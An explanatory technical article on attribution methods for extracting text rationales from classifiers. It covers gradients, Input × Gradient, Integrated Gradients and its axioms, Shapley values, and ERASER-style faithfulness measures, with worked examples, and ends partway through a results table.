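# Integrated Gradients and other attribution algorithms for extracting text rationales: faithfulness, optimisation and computational cost

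## What a text rationale is and how one is scored

A text rationale is a subset of an input's words presented as the reason for a model's output. When a classifier labels a film review positive, the rationale might be three highlighted words out of two hundred. Developers want rationales mainly to check the model. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, for example, that without a trustworthy account of which words mattered, nobody can rule out that a classifier relies on gender.

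Producing a rationale usually takes two steps. An attribution algorithm gives every token (a word or a piece of one) an importance score, and a cutting rule then keeps some tokens and drops the rest. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) describes attribution algorithms as "handcrafted", meaning that a person wrote the formula in advance. The formula has no trainable parameters of its own, so it works immediately on an existing classifier, which this literature calls the task model, but it can't be trained to give better rationales. Some researchers have replaced it with a learned extractor, a model that outputs the scores. Integrated Gradients is the best-known handcrafted formula and builds on a simpler one, Input × Gradient.

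### From words to a probability

Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "a slow film with a wonderful ending". A tokeniser splits the text into seven tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. Each vector has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many of the experiments on rationales use. Successive layers mix these vectors together, and the last layer produces one raw score for "positive" and one for "negative". The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1, in this case 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

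A backward pass goes through the same arithmetic in reverse. It applies the chain rule layer by layer to find the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if a number earlier in the calculation changed by a tiny amount. Training uses the gradients with respect to the model's parameters, because they show which way to adjust them. Attribution keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradients at the embeddings, because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts.

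### One number per word

For seven tokens in the base version of BERT, the backward pass gives 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers, and a rationale needs seven. The gradient norm takes the length of each token's gradient vector:

gradient norm of token i = ‖∇ᵢ f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the model's output for the class in question, and ∇ᵢ f(x) is its gradient at the embedding of token i. The gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, made early use of such derivatives on text, borrowing the method from computer vision. They plotted the absolute value for each dimension separately, and in "I hate the movie" the row for "hate" stood out in all three recurrent networks they had trained.

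Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the embedding value it belongs to and adds up the products:

Input × Gradient of token i = ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived this dot product by writing each word as a column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary. Looking up an embedding then becomes a matrix multiplication. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient, so Input × Gradient is a gradient with respect to the word's presence.

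This table uses invented two-dimensional embeddings to show how much the choice of formula matters. The gradients are of the raw score for "positive".

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Input × Gradient | Norm of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| slow | (−1, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.41 | −0.45 | 0.40 |
| film | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

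The gradient norm ranks "film" first. The output would change considerably if that embedding shifted, but at its current value the two products (0.2 and −0.2) cancel. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, which gradients measure, from saliency, the effect the actual word had on the prediction. A rationale is normally a claim about saliency.

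The last two columns start from the same products. Adding them up keeps the sign, so "slow" counts against "positive", but large products of opposite sign can cancel. Taking their norm prevents the cancelling but discards the sign, so "slow" looks like evidence for the prediction. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the norm with the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of dimensions and so ranks tokens exactly as Input × Gradient does. They rated each method on five properties, including faithfulness, and averaged the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For a BERT classifier on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the norm version scored 0.796 and the mean version 0.364. On the sentiment of tweets, the scores were 0.754 and 0.307. They suspect that averaging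 over so many dimensions smooths the differences away. The composite score also includes agreement with human annotators, so it doesn't isolate faithfulness, but the norm version also did well on faithfulness alone.

Deleting one token at a time needs no gradient. One removes the token, runs the model again and records the fall in the output:

deletion score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

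Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, similarly scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word was erased. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning that the correct label was more likely without it. Researchers delete a token by setting its embedding to zero, leaving it out, or replacing it with a mask token. For n tokens, the method takes n + 1 forward passes, which is eight for the review above and several hundred for a long one. Either gradient score takes one forward and one backward pass.

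If deletion means setting the embedding to zero, Input × Gradient estimates the deletion score with little computation. A first-order Taylor expansion (which replaces a curved function by its tangent) approximates the resulting fall in the output as ∇ᵢ f(x) · xᵢ, which is the Input × Gradient score. The estimate is exact for a linear model and becomes less reliable the more the function curves between the embedding and zero.

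In a 2015 paper, Li and colleagues found a case where derivatives gave misleading scores. Their simplest network correctly classed "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, yet nearly all the saliency fell on the second clause. The network labelled that clause positive when given it alone, so the words that must have led to the negative label had the lowest scores. Deletion can fail too. If a review calls a film wonderful twice, removing either "wonderful" leaves the other in place, so the output hardly changes and both words may score near zero.

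### Cutting the scores

The usual rule keeps the top k per cent of tokens. With k = 30, it keeps two words of the seven-word review. It ignores the size of the scores, so the rationale has the same relative length whether the model relied on one word or on fifteen. A score threshold lets the length vary but assumes that scores are comparable across texts; a fixed threshold may return nothing for one review and half the text for another. The contiguous rule picks the unbroken span, of a set length, that has the highest total score. It drops isolated high-scoring words and includes low-scoring ones that lie between high-scoring ones.

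People find contiguous spans easier to read. Jain and colleagues took 100 test items from each of two datasets and had three annotators guess the label from each rationale and rate its readability from 1 to 5. On passages from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, contiguous rationales from their method averaged 3.68 and scattered ones 2.50. On film reviews, the averages were 3.88 and 3.63. But contiguous spans chosen at random from the film reviews averaged 3.80, so the readability ratings depended mostly on the text being contiguous, rather than on which span the algorithm picked.

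The cutting rule can also determine which algorithm scores well. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports results for classifiers trained only on rationales from IMDB film reviews. With top-k rationales, the classifier's F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) was 59.7 for Integrated Gradients and 87.9 for an algorithm that multiplies a model's attention weights by their gradients. With contiguous rationales, the two algorithms scored 82.5 and 83.2.

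### Faithful and plausible

Readers' preference for unbroken text concerns plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue must be kept separate from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

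Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Words that people have marked as evidence do not help either, because they reflect what the model should have used, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too. Better user performance with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

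They also think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two measures in widest use come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, who built on earlier work by Mo Yu and colleagues. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class given the whole input x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the input without the rationale. Then:

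comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

The classifier calls the invented review positive with probability 0.90. If the rationale is "wonderful ending", removing it leaves "a slow film with a", and the probability of "positive" might fall to 0.35. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The rationale alone might give a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency would be 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency both indicate a faithful rationale. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the words suffice. A worse rationale, "film with", might leave the probability at 0.88 when removed and give 0.50 on its own, for a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.40.

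The class stays fixed throughout, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit in its formal restatement. When the probability of "positive" falls to 0.35, the classifier predicts "negative", but the formula still uses the probability of "positive". Either score can fall below zero. If someone offered "slow" as the rationale and the probability rose to 0.97 without it, comprehensiveness would be −0.07, which suggests that "slow" was not a reason for the prediction.

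Both measures are needed because a word can score well on one and badly on the other. In "a wonderful film with a wonderful ending", the first "wonderful" may well be enough for the prediction, but removing it changes little because the second is still there. In "not a bad film", removing "not" may flip the prediction, but "not" on its own does not favour either sentiment.

Both formulas require a set rationale length, k. DeYoung and colleagues either set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, or compute each metric after removing (or keeping) the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve, and it tests how the attribution scores rank the tokens rather than testing a single cutoff.

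Some papers use other versions of these scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed predictions instead of measuring falls in probability. With two classes, a drop from 0.90 to 0.55 therefore doesn't count, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does because it changes the prediction. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, reports the original scores alongside soft ones that perturb tokens according to their weights instead of removing them. Removing words also leaves incomplete text that is unlike the model's training data, a problem that *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises for sufficiency in particular.

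### The ERASER benchmark

DeYoung and colleagues published the formulas as part of ERASER, a benchmark that lets researchers compare methods using the same datasets and measures. It contains seven English datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. Average text length ranges from 16 tokens in e-SNLI to 4,761 in Evidence Inference, a collection of articles on clinical trials. Annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets for which the paper reports it.

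Three measures score a rationale's plausibility by comparing it with the human one. Suppose people marked "a wonderful ending" and the algorithm returned "wonderful ending". Intersection over union divides the two shared tokens by the three tokens that either side marked, giving 0.67. ERASER counts anything above 0.5 as a match and computes an F1 score from the matches. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single tokens. Here precision is 1 because people marked every returned token, recall is 0.67 because the algorithm returned two of the three marked tokens, and token F1 is 0.80. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) needs no fixed threshold. It is computed by varying the threshold over the raw scores, and it is higher when the algorithm ranks marked tokens above unmarked ones.

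Human annotations are incomplete even as a standard of plausibility. An annotator may stop after finding enough evidence for a label, so an algorithm can lose points for returning a relevant word that nobody marked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive annotations for part or all of the test data in some of the datasets.

### Attention weights as a rival

Many neural models have an attention mechanism, which computes a weighted average of the vectors at different positions in the text. The weights look like importance scores and can be read after a single forward pass. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that these weights often don't correlate with gradient-based scores, and that replacing them with a completely different set often leaves the prediction unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this does not rule out attention as an explanation,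 and proposed tests for when it can serve as one.

Bastings and Filippova approached the dispute by asking what people wanted from attention weights. They found that the goal was usually to learn which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the user was usually a model developer, who needs faithfulness. For this purpose, they argue, there is no good reason to use attention. The weights belong to one point in the computation, and by that point the vector at the position of "film" may already contain information from "wonderful". A gradient taken at the embeddings covers the whole path from input to output. Saving computation is a weak reason to prefer attention, because a gradient takes only one more backward pass and a line of code. They add that researchers sometimes check attention by comparing it with gradients, in which case they might as well use the gradients.

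Their paper is a position paper without new experiments, and ERASER's results support its argument less firmly than one might expect. These are the results for two of the seven datasets. LIME, the third method, fits a simple model to the task model's outputs on many altered copies of the text.

| Dataset and score | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
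| Film reviews, attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews, gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews, LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews, random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI, attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI, gradient | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI, LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI, random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, sometimes narrowly. Attention did slightly better on sufficiency in five of the seven. It also agreed better with human marks in six, which fits the suspicion that attention is more plausible than faithful. The case against attention depends more on the mixing of information between positions than on these scores.

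Bastings and Filippova themselves report a further objection, that most of the dispute concerned small classifiers of single texts, which barely need attention. Random attention weights hardly hurt these classifiers' accuracy, whereas uniform weights make a translation system much worse. Later work on transformers, the architecture behind BERT and current language models, still favours other scores over attention weights. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that scores based on Shapley values, which average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, did consistently well on text classification, with gradient-based scores next. In a preliminary look at sample sentences, raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with Shapley values for interactions between words. The gradients of the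 output with respect to the attention weights correlated better.

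## Integrated Gradients on a sentence

Input × Gradient can give a feature a score of zero even though the feature has changed the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, show this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, which is called saturation. Suppose the baseline, the reference input that stands for absent information, is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2. The output rises by 1 between them, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and Input × Gradient are both 0 there.

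In a text, x could be the number of times a review calls a film wonderful, with a classifier that needs only one mention. If there are two mentions, the gradient is 0 for both words. Input × Gradient therefore fails as deletion did on the repeated "wonderful", giving each word a score of 0 even though removing both would reduce the output to 0.

Saturation can leave a rationale intact. When a two-class classifier is nearly certain, the softmax multiplies every gradient by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the words keep their order. Saturation inside the network does more harm, because it can make the classifier almost insensitive to "wonderful" while it still responds to "film".

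Integrated Gradients averages the gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the output, so each "wonderful" gets ½.

### The formula and the algorithm

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. At a fraction α of the way, it has reached the point x′ + α(x − x′). The score of feature i is:

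IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output to explain. The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along it.

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. On each very short stretch of the line, every feature moves a little and changes the output by that movement times its gradient. The changes from all features add up to the total change in output on that stretch. A feature's score is the sum of its own changes over all stretches, so the scores together add up to the change in output from baseline to input.

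A computer can't evaluate infinitely many gradients, so it takes m evenly spaced steps and computes a Riemann sum:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This version uses the gradient at the far end of each interval, so with m = 1 it evaluates the gradient only at the input. If the baseline is also zero, the formula reduces to Input × Gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) includes this identity in its survey of attribution methods.

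For text, the features are the numbers in the embeddings. On the seven-token review from earlier, "a slow film with a wonderful ending", the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier and note the predicted class, "positive". From here on, F is the probability of that class.
2. Look up the embeddings. They form a table X with 7 rows and 768 columns.
3. Make a baseline table X′ of the same size and fill it with zeros.
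4. For each k from 1 to m, compute X′ + (k/m)(X − X′). With a zero baseline and 50 steps, this multiplies every embedding by 0.02, then by 0.04, and so on up to 1.
5. Feed each of these tables into the classifier just after the lookup. Run a forward and a backward pass, and keep the gradient of F at all 5,376 numbers.
6. Average the m tables of gradients.
7. Multiply each average by the matching entry of X − X′.
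8. Add up the 768 products in each row, which gives one score per token.
9. Compare the sum of the seven scores with F(X) − F(X′).

Step 5 skips the lookup because the scaled vectors don't belong to any word in the vocabulary. A cutting rule, such as keeping the top 30 per cent, then turns the scores into a rationale.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the extreme case of an unimportant word. They acknowledge that a text of zeros is not a valid input, unlike the black image they use for image classifiers. They also advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself instead of a difference between two outputs. A two-class classifier can't meet this condition for both classes, because its two probabilities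 at the baseline add up to 1 and at least one of them must be 0.5 or more.

### "Not good" by hand

A two-word sentence is small enough to work through completely. Let n stand for "not" and g for "good", with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent. Suppose the score for positive sentiment is:

F = g − 2ng

"Good" alone gives 1, "not" alone gives 0, and "not good" gives 1 − 2 = −1. The baseline, with both words absent, gives 0, so the scores should add up to −1.

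The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2n, and the gradient for "not" is −2g. At the input, where n and g are both 1, these are −1 and −2. Input × Gradient therefore gives "good" −1 and "not" −2. The sum is −3, three times the actual change.

On the straight line from the baseline, n and g both equal α. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which falls steadily from 0 to −2 and averages −1. The exact Integrated Gradients scores are therefore 0 for "good" and −1 for "not".

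With three steps, the Riemann sum uses α = ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The gradients for "good" are ⅓, −⅓ and −1, averaging about −0.33. For "not" they are −⅔, −4⁄3 and −2, averaging about −1.33.

| Computation | "not" | "good" | Sum | Convergence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (Input × Gradient) | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 steps | −1.33 | −0.33 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| 50 steps | −1.02 | −0.02 | −1.04 | 0.04 |
| Exact integral | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

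The convergence gap is the absolute difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output it should equal. In this example the gap is 2/m. The scores are too negative at every step count because the gradients are taken at the far end of each interval, where the negation is stronger. Taking the gradients once, at the halfway point, would have given the exact answer because both change at a constant rate. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the gap and add steps if it is too large. They usually found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the change in output.

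A small gap doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are accurate, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the sum. Take F = n² − g² with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. One step gives scores of 2 and −2 instead of the exact 1 and −1, but they still add up to the correct total of 0, so there is no gap.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues say that they could find no experiment to settle whether averaging gradients along a line is better than using some other formula. If removing the top-scoring features lowers the output, the attribution algorithm may be right, or the model may just be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data. If the scores look strange, either the algorithm or the model may be at fault. The researchers therefore wrote down properties that any attribution algorithm should have, which they call axioms, and looked for a formula that has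 them.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this requirement in the saturation example. Second, a feature that the function doesn't depend on must get a score of zero. Later papers often call this second part "dummy".

Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients satisfy it, since they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two algorithms that pass scores backwards through the network one layer at a time, do not. They replace gradients with ratios of differences between input and baseline, and the chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks:

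ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ when x₁ is below 1, but both are then zero or negative, so the outer ReLU outputs 0 in both networks and they compute the same function. At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation give different scores for the two networks.

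Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, such as 70 per cent of one plus 30 per cent of the other, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry means that if two features can be swapped without changing the function, and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they must get the same score.

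The features in these axioms are single numbers in an embedding, but a rationale consists of words. Adding up a word's 768 scores preserves completeness. Some researchers prefer to take the norm of the scores (see the previous section), but this breaks completeness because norms are never negative and so can't add up to a fall in the output. The first part of sensitivity also has little direct bearing on a sentence with a zero baseline, because it concerns inputs that differ from the baseline in one feature, and the sentence differs from it in every embedding.

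### Uniqueness, and its repair

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argue in two stages that the axioms lead to Integrated Gradients. They first consider methods that can follow any path from the baseline to the input, not just a straight line, with each path giving its own set of scores. Citing a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004, they state that these path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, the second part of sensitivity, linearity and completeness. They then prove that, among path methods, only the one that follows a straight line preserves symmetry.

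Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show how the path affects the scores with F = x₁x₂, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The path crosses a unit square, where the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1 for any path. The diagonal path gives each feature ½. A path that runs below the diagonal gives x₁ less than x₂, although swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged.

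Lerma and Lucas also found that the theorem is too strong. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same value as each other at the start of the path and again at the end. They constructed a path with a bend whose size depends on how far apart the two features are at either end. When the values are equal, the path is straight and the axiom holds, but otherwise the path can curve. They consider their path artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line. In text, though, two learned embedding values are hardly ever exactly equal, so the axiom places almost no restriction on the path for an actual sentence.

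The first stage has a more serious flaw. Friedman's theorem comes from economics, where the function gives the cost of a project and the features are the participants' demands. A larger demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that neither condition holds for a neural network. For instance, adding "not" to "good" lowers the output. Without these conditions the claim is false, because a path that overshoots and turns back also satisfies all four axioms but can produce negative scores where no average of paths without such turns would.

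Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output. The methods that remain are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline. Integrated Gradients, which uses a single straight path, is one of many such methods.

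The proof of completeness also needed repair, because the 2017 paper assumes only that the network is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas give Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This curve climbs from 0 to 1, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the gradient gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under the stronger conditions that the output changes no faster than some fixed rate and that gradients exist at almost every point of the path itself. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function has a crease along the whole line and therefore no gradient there, so Integrated Gradients is undefined on that path.

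In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) then found four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients, each built around a different requirement.

| Main requirement | What it means | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Affine scale invariance | Scores stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius | Symmetry; a single path on which no feature turns back |
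| Proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score is proportional to the feature's value | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If the output responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first gets at least as high a score per unit of change | Linearity, completeness, dummy |
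| Division of products | A product of powers divides its value between the features in proportion to their exponents | Scores for ever-closer Taylor approximations approach the scores for the function itself |

Affine scale invariance closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because it forces the path to keep the same shape for every baseline and input. It is also a natural requirement for embeddings, whose numbers have no units. *Interpretability*, a forum post, similarly argues that Integrated Gradients is the only method whose scores stay consistent when the coordinates change. Its proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed can't be applied to neural networks without an extra condition.

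Proportionality is harder to justify for text. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more sensible for dividing costs, for example among investors whose return depends only on the total invested. They doubt that one attribution method is best for everything, and suggest using the four requirements to judge where Integrated Gradients is preferable. A developer who rejects all four has no uniqueness result to rely on.

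### A rival that satisfies similar axioms

The best-known alternative is Shapley values, which come from game theory. They switch the features from baseline to input one at a time and average each feature's effect on the output over every possible order. Each order is a path with right-angled turns, so Shapley values satisfy the axioms of the repaired first stage. They also preserve symmetry, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017, when they gave an example in which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients disagree.

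The function is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from baseline to input, x₁ is the smaller feature, so the output depends only on x₁. Integrated Gradients therefore gives x₁ the full change of 1 and x₂ nothing. Shapley values instead switch the features from baseline to input one at a time. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and then rises to 1 when x₂ switches, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets it all. Averaging the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½.

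Both answers make sense, because a small increase in x₂ would have no effect, but without x₂ the output would be 0. The 2017 paper calls a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example that favours Integrated Gradients. Suppose the output is a¹⁰⁰b, where a and b are the distances of two features from their baselines, both equal to 2. Shapley values divide the output of 2¹⁰¹ equally between the features, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to the first, which appears in the product 100 times.

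The minimum example also shows a weakness of Integrated Gradients. At the input (1, 1.001), x₁ is still the smaller feature and gets the whole score, but at (1.001, 1), x₂ gets it. This tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other, while the Shapley values barely change. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients can be this sensitive for networks with ReLU or maximum functions. If the gradient changes at a limited rate as the input changes, the scores do too.

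Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because n features can switch in n! orders. Seven tokens have 5,040 orders, though these involve only 128 combinations of present and absent tokens. Twenty tokens have more than a million combinations. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this amount of computation as one reason for preferring a single path.

The two methods give the same scores for "not good". If "good" is added first, it scores 1 and "not" scores −2. If "not" is added first, it scores 0 and "good" scores −1. The averages are 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that methods satisfying the 2017 axioms tend to produce similar attributions. If so, agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either ranking is correct, because the shared axioms may be enough to explain it.

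### Completeness and the ranking of words

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the words. For "not good", the scores from both orders add up to −1, but the word with the largest absolute score is "not" in one order and "good" in the other, so a one-word rationale would differ between them. A formula that assigned the entire change to the first word of every text would also be complete.

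The division of credit between features also depends on the baseline. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives ½ to each feature with a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ with a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines, but the second measures only what x₂ added once x₁ was present.

A complete set of scores also does not predict what will happen when someone removes a word. Integrated Gradients gives "good" a score of 0 in "not good", because "good" adds 1 by itself and its half of the interaction with "not" subtracts 1. Yet removing "good" changes the output from −1 to 0. Input × Gradient fails completeness by a wide margin here, but its scores of −1 for "good" and −2 for "not" equal the words' deletion scores, which measure how much the output changes when each word is present rather than removed. A test based on deleting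 single words would therefore favour Input × Gradient over Integrated Gradients, despite its larger convergence gap.

A single score per word can't represent how the words interact. In "not good", "not" reverses "good", and neither −1 nor 0 conveys that. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method doesn't address interactions between features or the logic a network applies to them. Researchers have since extended it to pairs of features by integrating second derivatives, which measure how one feature changes the effect of another.

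The axioms therefore rule out some bad formulas but don't establish that a rationale is faithful. Experiments are needed to test whether the task model relied on the highest-ranked words, even though the 2017 paper used axioms because it considered the available experiments unreliable.

### Questions, translations and answers

The first applications to text were demonstrations. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables, to predict whether the answer to a question would be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a string of text. Programmers had long written rules for this by hand, such as treating "when" at the start of a question as a sign that the answer is a date. The researchers wanted to find new rules by seeing which words the network had learned to use.

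Many of the high-scoring words matched the familiar rules, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer. "Total number" also indicated a numeric answer, which the researchers present as a new rule. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. The researchers considered this an undesirable correlation that the network had learned from its data.

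The paper shows nine questions and reports no faithfulness score. Agreement with rules that people already use is evidence of plausibility. The finding about "charles" is more interesting because it goes against what a person would expect. One could test it by putting other names into the same question and checking whether the prediction changes, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

They also applied the method to a translation system, explaining the probability of each output token separately. The baseline set all the input embeddings to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the attribution for the German "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "Morgen" went to "morning". The system was so non-linear that approximating the integral took 100 to 1,000 steps.

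In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) also measured the rationales. They studied BERT and three older networks, BiDAF, DCN and QANet, on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a span of words from a passage of 100 to 300 words. They computed Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps, and ranked the words by the norm of each word's vector of scores. Then they replaced words with zeros, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model's answer was wrong. The removed words formed the rationale, so its length could vary between questions.

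BERT's answer changed after the fewest removals, on average 7.2 per cent of the passage, compared with 16.1 per cent for BiDAF, 16.5 for QANet and 21.5 for DCN. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the models can identify what matters to their predictions. That conclusion is too generous, because the answer is part of the passage and replacing it with zeros is enough to make the model wrong. Any ranking that puts the answer near the top will therefore do well. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't compare the ranking with a simple alternative, such as removing the answer first or removing words at random.

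Two annotators also marked the important words for each of 500 questions, with instructions not to mark only the answer. The table gives the precision of the models' rationales (how much of each rationale the annotators had also marked) and their recall (how much of the human rationale each one contained).

| Model | Precision, with answer | Recall, with answer | Precision, without answer | Recall, without answer |
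|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9% | 17.5% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| BiDAF | 85.8% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| QANet | 83.1% | 19.6% | 28.3% | 8.2% |
| DCN | 65.1% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 14.4% |

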